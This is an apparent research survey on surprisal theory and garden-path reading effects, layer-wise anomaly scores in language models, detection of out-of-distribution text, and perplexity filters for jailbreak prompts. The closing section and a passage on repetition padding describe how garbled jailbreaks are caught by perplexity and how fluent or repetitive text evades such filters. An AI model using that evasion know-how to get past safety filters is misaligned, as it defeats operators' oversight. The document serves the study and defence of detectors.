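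Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, set out the reasoning behind the theory. Hale imagined a reader who keeps in mind every grammatical structure that fits the words so far, each with a probability. A new word rules some of them out, and its surprisal is

$$s_t = -\log_2 \frac{\text{probability of the structures that fit after the word}}{\text{probability of the structures that fitted before it}}$$

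A word that eliminates structures holding 15/16 of the probability has a surprisal of 4 bits. Levy showed that surprisal also equals the KL divergence between the reader's beliefs after the word and before it. The proof is short if each structure includes the words of the sentence. Every surviving structure's probability is divided by the probability of the new word, so the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one is the word's surprisal. The average of these logarithms is therefore also the surprisal.

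On this account, a word's difficulty depends only on the total probability of the structures it eliminates, not on which structures they are or what the reader must do to replace them. An operator who uses a generic surprise score to detect every kind of trouble relies on a similar assumption.

To test the theory, researchers need the probabilities that human readers assign to words. They used to estimate these by asking volunteers for the next word of a sentence and counting the answers. This works badly for unlikely words. If a word has a probability of one in a thousand, usually none of 100 volunteers will supply it. The same is true of a word with a probability of one in a million, although the two words' surprisals differ by 10 bits. Researchers now mostly take the probabilities from language models.

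These probabilities match human reading difficulty well on ordinary text. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, cite studies that found a robust correlation between surprisal and reading time in several languages. Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence that language models predict reading times better than volunteers' guesses do. They also report that larger language models predict reading times worse, even though they predict text better. Models about the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, fit human readers best.

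### Sentences that mislead the reader

Ordinary text contains few sentences with difficult grammar, so it is a weak test of a theory meant to cover them. Psycholinguists therefore write *garden-path sentences*, whose beginnings suggest the wrong structure, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Most readers first assume that the girl gave food to the lamb. The word "remained" does not fit that reading, so they have to work out that somebody fed lamb to the girl. In the control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", the words "who was" prevent the mistake. The *garden-path effect* is how much longer readers spend on the same words in the misleading sentence than in the control.

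Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) found that surprisal predicted the existence of garden-path effects but greatly underestimated their size. Their two sets of reading data came from 73 and 224 people, too few to establish which kinds of garden path are hardest. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 2,000 readers. Each participant read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 experimental ones, pressing a key to reveal one word at a time. The interval between presses counted as the reading time.

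Huang and colleagues used the ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, allowing for word length, frequency and position. They then applied this rate to the garden-path sentences. If surprisal theory is right, the rate should be the same in both.

GPT-2's surprisals predicted a much smaller slowdown than readers showed. In sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, the effect was largest at the word after "remained", where readers took 202.1 milliseconds longer in the misleading version. GPT-2's surprisals predicted 7.1 milliseconds. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen give a simplified calculation for "remained" and the two words after it. GPT-2's surprisal there is about 4 bits higher in the misleading version, and each bit adds about 2 milliseconds, so the predicted slowdown is 8 milliseconds. Readers took more than 300 milliseconds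 longer, which at that rate would require 150 additional bits.

Surprisal rose at the right words in most of the constructions that Huang and colleagues tested, and an alarm does not need to predict reading delays to the millisecond. But surprisal also failed to rank the constructions by difficulty. Readers slowed by 150.2 milliseconds in sentences like "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", but by only 63.9 milliseconds in sentences like "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm". The slowdowns predicted from surprisal were too similar to tell apart across all three kinds of garden-path sentence.

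The size of a slowdown is also a poor guide to how wrong a sentence is. Grammatical errors, as in "the doctors stops working", slowed readers by 57.4 milliseconds, much less than the grammatical sentence about feeding the lamb did. Huang and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss such an error as a misprint, whereas a garden path forces them to rebuild the sentence. Even then they may not succeed, since readers correctly answered only 44.1% of questions such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?", which tested whether they had resolved this kind of ambiguity.

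### Reading on and going back

Key presses cannot show what a reader does during a delay. For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people who read the same materials with the whole sentence in view. They compared the recordings with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models of many sizes and designs.

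When readers moved straight from the critical word to the next one, surprisal explained the delay fairly well. Averaged over the three kinds of garden-path sentence, they spent 17 milliseconds longer on the critical word in the misleading version, and GPT-2 predicted 12. The 95% interval for the human estimate is 6 to 27 milliseconds, so the two figures are compatible.

Surprisal did not explain how often readers looked back. They looked back from the critical word 92% more often in the misleading sentence than in the control, but the main models predicted an increase of at most 8%. When readers did look back, they took 584 milliseconds longer than in the control sentence to get past the word after the critical one, measured from when they first reached it. The models predicted an increase of at most 29 milliseconds.

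Surprisal alone cannot fully account for difficulty, even if each further bit adds more difficulty than the last, because words with the same surprisal can differ in difficulty. Timkey, Huang and colleagues tested this by comparing words with a surprisal between 12 and 15 bits under GPT-2. Readers who looked back took an average of 1,840 milliseconds to pass the next word after critical words, and 802 milliseconds after words in ordinary sentences.

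This comparison is the most relevant one for anomaly detection. A threshold of 12 bits would flag both groups of words, and a threshold of 15 bits would flag neither. Distinguishing words that only surprise readers from words that break their interpretation requires other information, such as the sentence structure the reader had in mind.

### Whether the theory or the model is at fault

These failures have two possible explanations. Difficulty may depend on something besides surprisal, such as the work of repairing a wrong interpretation, which psycholinguists call *reanalysis*. Or surprisal theory may be right about people, but language models may assign words different probabilities than people do. Several groups have pursued the second explanation by changing the model or by splitting surprisal into parts.

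Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022), in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, asked whether language models give too little weight to grammar. A word can be improbable because it is rare or because it requires an unusual structure. To separate these causes, they trained a model to predict both the next word and its *supertag*, a detailed grammatical label describing how the word combines with its neighbors. The surprisal of the supertag measures grammatical improbability alone. For example, "microbes" after "the newfound" has a high word surprisal but a low supertag surprisal, because the grammar makes a noun likely there.

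Giving supertag surprisal its own rate in milliseconds per bit usually increased the predicted garden-path effects, but the predictions were still at most about a tenth the size of the human effects. Arehalli and colleagues conclude that language models underweight grammar, but that this explains little of the gap. Their measure is limited because a supertag describes a single word, not the structure of the whole sentence.

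Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested another difference between people and models in May 2026. A person may be able to keep only a few interpretations in mind, while a language model may in effect average over a great many. The *parse multiplicity mismatch hypothesis* says that this is why models find garden paths too easy. If $T$ is a possible structure (a *parse*) of the words so far, the probability of the next word is an average over parses:

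$$p(w_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_T p(w_t \mid T, \text{context})\;p(T \mid \text{context})$$

Suppose the correct parse has a probability of 5% and makes "remained" 10% likely, while the wrong parse has a probability of 95% and makes the word only 0.01% likely. The word's overall probability is then about 0.5%, and its surprisal is 7.6 bits. For a reader who has already dropped the correct parse, the word's probability is 0.01% and its surprisal is 13.3 bits, almost 6 bits higher.

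Timkey, Dillon and Linzen used *recurrent neural network grammars*, models that predict a sentence's words together with its structure, and let them keep between 1 and 1,000 parses at each word. The predicted garden-path effects were largest with roughly 2 to 10 parses, as the hypothesis suggests. The effects were smallest with a single parse, because the models then parsed even the control sentences badly. But at every setting, the predicted effects were far smaller than the human slowdowns.

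To find the most that forgetting could explain, the researchers removed every parse compatible with the correct interpretation before the models reached "remained". The predicted slowdown was still far too small, because the models did not give the word a low enough probability under the wrong interpretation, even though it is ungrammatical there. Keeping few parses also made the models worse at predicting reading times in ordinary sentences, so a fixed memory limit cannot explain both kinds of reading. These results don't rule out that a spike in surprisal triggers reanalysis and that the repair then takes additional time.

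Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, proposed measuring that repair more directly. Hale was thus a coauthor of an alternative to the theory he had founded. The proposal starts from a way of splitting surprisal in two. Let $Y$ be the grammatical structure alone, without the words. Then

$$s_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid w_{\le t})\,\|\,p(Y \mid w_{<t})\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(w_t \mid Y, w_{<t})\big]$$

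The first term measures how much the new word changes the reader's beliefs about the structure. The second measures how improbable the word is given the structure, averaged over the updated beliefs. The last words of "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" change beliefs about the structure by similar amounts, but "table" is much more surprising.

Zhou and colleagues measured only how much each word changed the probabilities of possible sentence structures. They trained a parser to assign probabilities to whole structures while the later words were hidden, and compared those probabilities before and after each word. They used the Rényi divergences, a family related to the KL divergence, instead of the KL divergence itself. The Rényi divergences that give more weight to changes in the most likely structures came closest to the human data.

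Their score put the three kinds of garden path in the right order of difficulty, which neither word surprisal nor supertag surprisal did. The order was still right when they used only ordinary sentences to set how many milliseconds of slowdown each unit of the score predicted. But the score underestimated the slowdowns, and within each kind of garden path it was no better than the alternatives at identifying the harder sentences.

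Ranking three constructions correctly is modest evidence, because only six rankings are possible. Zhou and colleagues also report that results with another common style of grammatical annotation often failed to match the human pattern. Their account is not the only one that gets the order right, since *An information-theoretic model of shallow and deep language comprehension* (2024) reproduces the relative sizes of the same three effects with a model in which reading time depends on how strongly rival interpretations compete.

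In April 2026, Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any neural language model could explain garden-path effects through surprisal, and tried to build one. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences to bring its surprisals, converted to milliseconds, as close as possible to human reading times. In each of 23 rounds, they held out one sentence pair of each kind for testing and trained on sentences that contained none of the held-out pairs' ambiguous verbs or critical words.

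The table shows the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 small predicted for the word after the critical one. The human figures come from Huang and colleagues, who prepared the data somewhat differently.

| Misleading sentence | Human slowdown | Predicted before fine-tuning | Predicted after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained… | 202 ms | 7% | 73% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained… | 150 ms | 15% | 73% |
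| The girl found the lamb remained… | 64 ms | 19% | 83% |

The fine-tuned models generalized across constructions. A model fine-tuned only on sentences of the first kind predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for the third kind, up from 9.6 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models also predicted reading times better in three collections of ordinary text. But they became somewhat worse at predicting the text itself, and GPT-2 small's perplexity on one collection of stories rose from 53 to 80.

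This weakens the argument that surprisal must be the wrong measure because every available model failed. But it doesn't show that people's expectations match the fine-tuned model's probabilities. As Yoshida and colleagues point out, surprisal theory requires only that *some* set of probabilities predicts reading times. If researchers are allowed to find those probabilities by training a model on the reading times, hardly any result could refute the theory.

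Yoshida and colleagues looked for a limit to this flexibility. Readers are slower at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", and most researchers attribute this to memory rather than surprise. Fine-tuning on such sentences captured at most 22% of the slowdown and usually made predictions for ordinary text worse, so the method cannot imitate every kind of difficulty, at least with this little data. Nobody has yet reported testing the method on the eye-tracking results, which are a harder test. The fine-tuned models learned from key presses, which do not separate reading on from going back, and the 409 sets of estimates came from models without this fine-tuning.

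The fine-tuned model's surprisals fit garden-path sentences because its builders measured the reading difficulty they wanted to predict and trained the model on those measurements. Its output still has the form of a negative log-probability, but for anomaly detection, this training makes it a specialized detector of reading difficulty rather than a generic surprise signal.

### Two responses in the brain

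Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also suggest that processing an improbable word is different from repairing one's reading of a sentence. Scalp electrodes pick up a negative voltage shift, the *N400*, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for words that fit their context badly. Frank and colleagues reported in 2015 that its size correlates with a word's surprisal under a language model. A later positive shift, the *P600*, begins around 600 milliseconds after the word, and researchers have linked it to detecting errors and to difficulty fitting a word into the sentence.

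Word surprisal and the N400, an early brain response to a word, can differ when a sentence reverses the usual roles. In "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served", the customer serves the waitress, so "served" is much less expected than in the normal version. Yet Chow and colleagues found in 2016 that swapping the roles left the N400 almost unchanged, while replacing one of the people with somebody less suited to the verb increased it. The N400 seems to depend on whether the words belong together, and not yet on who does what to whom. In other experiments with reversed roles, the P600, a later response, increased although the N400 did not.

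A study that recorded eye movements and brain activity together, which Timkey, Huang and colleagues discuss, suggests that the N400 and the P600 differ in how they relate to rereading. Anomalous words at the end of a sentence produced an N400 whether or not the reader looked back, but a large P600 only when the reader did. This matches the eye-tracking data, where surprisal explained reading on but not going back. Psycholinguists once hoped that the N400 responded to meaning and the P600 to grammar, but role reversals contradict this because they are grammatical and only their meaning is odd.

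The N400 is therefore not a perfect stand-in for surprisal. A language model that represents the roles correctly would assign "served" a higher surprisal in the reversed sentence, whereas the N400 barely rises. The recordings do show that a single early signal can miss an anomaly that the same brain registers a moment later.

### Surprise at different layers of a language model

Researchers can look for similar differences inside a language model, which processes each word through a series of layers. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, tested three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers. They ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through each model and fitted a Gaussian to the activations at every layer. The score of a new sentence is the sum of its tokens' negative log densities, which is the squared Mahalanobis distance in another form. They then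 compared normal sentences with anomalous versions of them, and measured the difference at each layer as

$$\text{surprisal gap} = \frac{\text{mean}(s_{\text{anomalous}} - s_{\text{normal}})}{\text{standard deviation}(s_{\text{anomalous}} - s_{\text{normal}})}$$

In RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three, grammatical errors such as "the cats won't eating the food" raised the score from layer 3 or 4 onward. Anomalies of meaning, such as a plane that "laughed on the runway", generally had little effect before layer 9. Violations of common sense, such as a customer who serves a waitress, had almost no effect at any layer.

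The lowest layers responded mostly to how rare a word was. Rare tokens had activations far from the average, and this effect weakened toward the upper layers. A Gaussian fitted to an early layer would therefore flag unusual vocabulary, while one fitted to a later layer would flag odd grammar or meaning.

For most tests, Li and colleagues also hid the word that differed between the two versions and checked which candidate the model gave a higher probability. The table compares the two methods for RoBERTa. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a method picked out the anomalous version, so guessing would score about 50%. The Gaussian results come from layer 11, which did best on a large test of grammatical judgments.

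| Anomalous sentence | Gaussian score | Probability of the hidden word |
|---|---|---|
| These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| The plane sailed through the air and laughed on the runway. | 90.6% | 98.1% |
| Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime. | 48.5% | 93.9% |
| The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served. | 43.2% | Not tested |

The third row is the most informative. RoBERTa had learned that prosecutors more often accuse defendants than sheriffs, since its word probabilities reflected this in 94% of pairs, but distance from the average activation showed no sign of it. Li and colleagues caution that the two methods differ in other ways. The Gaussian score sums over every token in the sentence, which can obscure the one that matters, and it uses the full sentence instead of one with a hidden word. Using only the most surprising token lowered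 accuracy on the grammar test from 83.0% to 77.3%.

The role reversals are weaker evidence because the test had only 44 pairs. It also had no comparison with word probabilities, because that comparison required sentences that differ in a single token. The test therefore cannot show whether RoBERTa failed to represent the roles or represented them in a way that the Gaussian did not detect.

The division by layer also has exceptions. One set of semantic anomalies, in which a pilot "amazed the airplane", raised the score in early layers, much as grammatical errors did. On one small set of commonsense violations, the Gaussian reached 75% while word probabilities were no better than chance. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical errors produced a clear gap at any layer. Which anomalies stand out from the average therefore depends on the model as well as the layer, and results from these small models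 may not hold for current ones.

### Comparing a word with its alternatives

A different remedy keeps the output probabilities but changes how a detector uses them. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz proposed a score for text anomalies, *oddballness*, that allows for how uncertain the model was. It adds up how much more probable each better candidate was than the token that occurred:

$$\text{oddballness}(x) = \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; p(y) - p(x)\big)$$

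If 1,024 surnames are equally likely, each has a surprisal of 10 bits but an oddballness of 0. If a proverb's usual last word has a probability of 0.99 and a word with a probability of 1/1024 appears instead, that word also has a surprisal of 10 bits, but its oddballness is about 0.99.

Graliński and colleagues tested oddballness on finding grammatical errors without training on labeled examples, and it worked better than flagging low-probability tokens. Grammatical errors suit it because the correct form is usually a much more probable alternative. It works less well where the model doesn't strongly favor any token. If a model can't predict somebody's telephone number, a wrong digit is about as probable as the right one, so the wrong digit's oddballness is close to 0.

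## Language models reading text from an unfamiliar source

The misleading sentences and role reversals in the last section differ from normal text by a word or a structure. A text can also be unfamiliar as a whole, even if no single sentence is odd, because it comes from a different source than the normal data. For example, hospital notes are unfamiliar to a model that mostly reads news. Perplexity should work well here because it measures how poorly the model predicts its input. But activations also carry information about topic and style, so a detector that uses them might do better.

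### Perplexity and activations on five sources

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, compared the two approaches on Pythia-160M, a small open language model trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. They treated text from the Pile as normal and text from five other sources as anomalous. Two of the detectors they tested average the activations of all tokens in a text. One then computes the average's Mahalanobis distance, and the other computes its distance from its nearest neighbors among normal texts. Their own detector, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with *attention pooling*, a weighted average that can emphasize particular tokens. The table gives AUROC values.

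| Anomalous source | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbors | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from 4chan, an online forum | 0.651 | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.880 |
| Companies' annual reports | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.681 |
| Articles on long COVID | 0.895 | 0.755 | 0.706 | 0.918 |
| Clinical records | 0.859 | 0.757 | 0.756 | 0.864 |
| Twitter | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.991 |
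| Mean | 0.776 | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.867 |

Perplexity beat both simpler activation detectors on every source except annual reports, where it was slightly worse than guessing. Annual reports use a lot of standard wording, which may make them easy to predict even for a model that has seen few of them. Low entropy similarly made unfamiliar house numbers hard to detect with image models.

Attention pooling had the best mean, but its lead depends on the measure. With each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of normal texts, attention pooling caught 44% of the anomalous texts on average and perplexity caught 41%. On 4chan posts, attention pooling had a much higher AUROC but caught only 12%, while perplexity caught 27%. Attention pooling scored most of the posts above most normal texts, but it scored some normal texts higher still, so the threshold missed most of the posts. On the articles about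 long COVID, attention pooling caught 60% and perplexity caught 31%.

The test covers one very small model. Hofmann and colleagues point out that even finding unfamiliar text for a large commercial model is difficult, because its training data are broad and often secret.

### Why averaging activations loses information

Hofmann and colleagues illustrate the problem using texts of two tokens, each with two activations. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In anomalous texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every token in the anomalous texts is far from where normal tokens lie, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no detector that uses only the average can separate them.

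Their repair starts by splitting the squared Mahalanobis distance into a sum over directions $w_j$:

$$d^2 = \sum_j \left(w_j^{\top}\bar z - w_j^{\top}\mu\right)^2$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average activation of the text and $\mu$ is the average over normal texts. AP-OOD keeps this sum but computes a separate weighted average for each direction. A token with activations $z_s$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w_j^{\top} z_s)}{\sum_r \exp(\beta\, w_j^{\top} z_r)}$$

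so tokens that point along $w_j$ count for more. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favor them. At $\beta = 0$ all tokens have equal weight and, with enough directions, the score is the Mahalanobis distance again. The detector pools the tokens of the whole normal collection in the same way to get its reference point.

In the two-token example, let $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$. The tokens of a normal text have values of 2 and −2 along this direction, with weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled value is about 1.93. Both tokens of an anomalous text have the value 0, so the pooled value is 0. The reference value is also 1.93, so the squared distance is 0 for the normal text and about 3.7 for the anomalous text.

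AP-OOD learns its directions by minimizing the distances of normal texts, with a penalty that stops the directions from shrinking to zero. Hofmann and colleagues chose other settings, including $\beta$, by testing candidates on auxiliary outlier texts. The detector therefore benefited slightly from examples of anomalies, which perplexity did not need.

Hofmann and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights in an experiment with PEGASUS, a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC news articles. They tested whether the model's activations on the input could be used to detect articles and conversations from four other sources. The mean AUROC was 0.841 with $\beta = 0$ and 0.990 with $\beta = 0.25$. It rose most, from 0.668 to 0.978, for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, which most resemble the BBC's.

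Hofmann and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the summaries that PEGASUS wrote, which had a mean AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.860 for the Mahalanobis distance of the output activations. In a similar test on English-to-French translation, the two measures were nearly equal, at 0.723 and 0.715. They attribute the difference to the tasks. An article has many good summaries, so a summarizer is uncertain about its wording even on familiar input, whereas a translator has fewer choices for a given sentence.

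Greater complexity alone does not explain the success of attention pooling. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared detectors on embeddings from early and recent language models. It found that neural network detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbors, and that the quality of the embeddings mattered much more. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) likewise found that how well Mahalanobis distance worked in vision models varied widely with the pretraining data and the fine-tuning.

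### Length as a false clue

Texts from different sources usually differ in length, so a detector can appear to recognize a source when it is only responding to length. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. They treated long newsgroup posts as normal and short film reviews as anomalous, and scored each text by its total likelihood under Llama 2, an open language model. The AUROC was 0.008, because short texts have a higher total likelihood than long ones almost regardless of content.

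Their remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the model on normal text and compare the two likelihoods:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

A high value means that learning about normal text did little to help the model predict the text being scored. Length affects both likelihoods, so most of its effect cancels, and the AUROC rose to 1.000. Perplexity already corrects for length because it averages over tokens, but scores computed from activations have no standard length correction.

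Saghir used *length matching* to test how much length contributes to several of these scores on Qwen3-0.6B, another small open model. This method sorts texts into bins by token count and draws equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each bin. It changes which texts are compared but leaves their scores unchanged.

One score combined how widely the activations of a text's tokens scatter with how far their average moves between layers. Saghir adapted it from a detector of hallucinated answers. On a collection of text messages, it separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the messages were matched for length. On jailbreak prompts, length matching lowered the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.455.

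Some scores rose after matching for length. On spam, the score based on distance from the normal average in nine summary features rose slightly, from 0.828 to 0.848, and a score based on how much a text's distance from normal changes between layers rose from 0.528 to 0.805. The matched figures cover only lengths that both groups share, and for spam Saghir could keep just 30% of the messages. A service whose spam really is longer could legitimately use length as a signal, but it would not need a language model to measure length.

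Length may also explain why two experiments on the same collection of text messages disagree about perplexity. Zhang and colleagues detected spam by total likelihood with an AUROC of 0.960, which they attribute to deliberate misspellings. Saghir used average surprisal per token on length-matched messages and got 0.298, so the spam was usually more predictable than the ordinary messages. Before matching, spam in Saghir's sample was on average more than twice as long as ordinary messages, so it could have a high total surprisal even with predictable words. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two experiments used different models.

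### A distant center and a tight cluster

Distance from the normal average ranked hateful tweets backward, although a classifier trained on labeled examples could partly separate them using the same nine features. These results come from length-matched texts, so length does not explain the backward ranking.

Saghir explains the reversal by splitting the average squared distance of a group into two parts. Let $z$ be the features of a text, $\mu$ the normal reference, $P$ the matrix that rescales the features, and $\nu$ the center of the group. Write

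$$z - \mu = (z - \nu) + (\nu - \mu)$$

and expand the square. Deviations from a group's own center average to zero, so the cross terms vanish and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\mu)^{\top}P(z-\mu)\right] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{displacement}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(z-\nu)^{\top}P(z-\nu)\right]}_{\text{spread}}$$

Suppose the normal group has a displacement of 0 and a spread of 9, and an odd group has a displacement of 4 and a spread of 3. The squared distances average 9 in the normal group and 7 in the odd group. The odd group has moved away from the reference, but its members are closer to it on average, so they look more normal.

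Averages alone do not determine how individual texts rank. If the spread in the example comes equally from nine independent bell-shaped features, a random odd text is farther from the reference than a random normal one in about 36% of pairs. If a single bell-shaped feature accounts for all the displacement and spread, the averages are still 9 and 7, but the figure is about 49%, so the ranking is barely reversed.

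The table shows how the anomalous group differed from the normal one in Saghir's held-out tests. A positive number means the anomalous group had the larger value.

| Anomalous texts | Difference in displacement | Difference in spread | AUROC of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 |
| Toxic messages to a chatbot | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 |
| Toxic comments from Civil Comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 |
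| Ironic tweets | +0.27 | −1.75 | 0.435 |
| Jailbreak prompts | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 |
| Spam messages | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 |

Distance worked only where the center of the anomalous group had moved far enough. To test the role of spread, Saghir used the labels to stretch or shrink each anomalous group around its own center until its spread matched that of the normal group. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 on hateful tweets but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 on spam, where a wide spread had been helping. This adjustment can't fix the detector in practice, because an operator who already knew which texts were anomalous would not need a detector.

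Fixes that use only normal texts also worked poorly. A score that treats unusually small distances as suspicious, much like the typicality test for images, raised the AUROC for toxic comments from 0.468 to 0.502 but lowered it for spam from 0.831 to 0.691. Reversing the ranking for hateful tweets would give an AUROC of 0.556, well below the labeled classifier's 0.644.

The reversal is not general. In ten further evaluations, the AUROC was clearly above chance (0.5) in five and too uncertain to distinguish from chance in the other five. The first five included prompt injections (0.711) and unfamiliar categories of encyclopedia entry (0.792). Even for toxic chatbot messages, the reversal is uncertain, because the 95% interval of 0.374 to 0.540 includes chance. A first test on Civil Comments was inconclusive, and the reversal became clear only in a second, larger test.

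Saghir works alone and tested models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones. The nine features also came from a search that used labeled examples of some of the same tasks, although the reversals remained when Saghir repeated the search without the task in question. Most importantly, toxic text counted as the anomaly in three of the four reversals in the table. The toxic and normal texts came from the same collection, and a model trained on web text has probably seen plenty of both. These tests therefore show that distance is a poor detector of toxicity, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can recognize a new source.

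When safe and toxic texts come from different sources, distance can appear to detect toxicity very well. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance on safe and toxic text. In their benchmark tests, the safe texts came from collections of instructions for AI assistants, and the harmful texts came from separate datasets, including Civil Comments. A detector could do well on these tests by distinguishing instructions from online comments. Saghir drew both groups from Civil Comments and got an AUROC of 0.467.

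### Changes that favor perplexity

Perplexity detects unfamiliar text best when the new source uses less predictable wording, and worst when only the topic changes or the new text is repetitive. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, made a similar distinction between two kinds of shift. In a *background shift*, the style or domain changes but the features that determine a text's label do not, as when a film review classifier receives restaurant reviews. In a *semantic shift*, the label is new, as when a news classifier receives a story on a subject outside its categories.

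They compared the perplexity of GPT-2, fine-tuned on normal text, with the confidence of a classifier trained on the same text's labels. Perplexity detected 11 of 12 background shifts better. In distinguishing film reviews from Yelp reviews of businesses, for example, its AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.575 for the classifier. The classifier did better on both semantic shifts, with an AUROC of 0.789 on news stories from new categories, where perplexity had 0.602, and 0.888 on encyclopedia entries, where perplexity had 0.754.

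Activations can have the same advantage over perplexity when topics change. The table gives AUROC values from Saghir's comparison, which used length-matched texts and a pretrained model without fine-tuning.

| Normal and anomalous texts | Perplexity | Nearest neighbors | Distance in nine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news and sports news | 0.539 | 0.924 | 0.751 |
| Ordinary messages and spam | 0.298 | 0.925 | 0.867 |
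| Benign and jailbreak prompts | 0.760 | 0.684 | 0.847 |
| Non-toxic and toxic chatbot messages | 0.591 | 0.336 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary and hateful tweets | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.398 |

Sports news is no harder to predict than world news, but averaged activations reflect the difference in topic. Perplexity beat the activation scores on the two kinds of toxic text only because those scores were near or below chance, and perplexity was not far above chance either.

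Fine-tuning makes likelihood more sensitive to topic, though labels can help detection more. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on requests outside the 150 purposes a dialogue system was built to handle. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.821, and their likelihood ratio had 0.917. A Mahalanobis detector that used the labels of the known purposes reached 0.982. On another set of requests, with only five known purposes, the likelihood ratio did slightly better than the Mahalanobis detector, with 0.993 compared with 0.978.

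Perplexity can fail to detect repetitive text even in a background shift. When Arora and colleagues used it to score sentence pairs padded with five copies of the phrase "and true is true", the AUROC was 0.196. Each copy makes the next one easier to predict, so the padding lowered the average surprisal even though no normal writer would write such text. They warn that an attacker could use repetition to evade a perplexity detector.

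High perplexity also doesn't show that the model will perform badly on a new source. The film review classifier was 93.8% accurate on its own data and 94.4% accurate on the Yelp reviews, which perplexity reliably flagged. Arora and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on a new source of sentence pairs, but the AUROC for detecting that source with perplexity was 0.946, slightly lower than for the harmless change to Yelp.

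## Perplexity filters for jailbreak prompts

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are garbled text generated by a program, while others are fluent text that a person could have written. Garbled text is very hard for language models to predict, so in 2023 researchers proposed using perplexity to filter it out.

### Perplexity combined with length

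*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) measured the perplexity of 1,407 garbled prompts under GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that counted as real attacks were above 200. The paper also measured about 175,000 benign prompts from seven collections. Most had much lower perplexity, but some exceeded the attacks by a factor of ten. Many of those were very short, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages.

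Short texts are a problem for perplexity filters because one odd token changes the average surprisal of a short text far more than it would in a long one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that misspelling the last word of "This film is good" as "goodd" raises the sentence's GPT-2 perplexity from 137 to 1,045. A single typing error can therefore give a short prompt a perplexity that a long prompt would reach only with many improbable tokens.

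The garbled attacks were long, so length helps to distinguish them from short, odd and harmless messages. Alon and Kamfonas gave both numbers, perplexity and length in tokens, to LightGBM, a program that learns a classifier made of many small decision trees. They trained it on labeled attacks and benign prompts, and evaluated it with the $F_2$ score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight:

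$$F_2 = \frac{5 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{4 \cdot \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On the test set, a perplexity threshold of 1,000 had an $F_2$ of 87.2%, and the classifier had 94.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 garbled attacks but none of the 23 fluent, human-written ones. The published scores imply that a perplexity threshold of 400 flagged about 270 of roughly 26,000 benign test prompts, while the classifier flagged at most a few. The benign prompts came mostly from collections of instructions and questions, and Alon and Kamfonas note that data from real conversations would be a better test.

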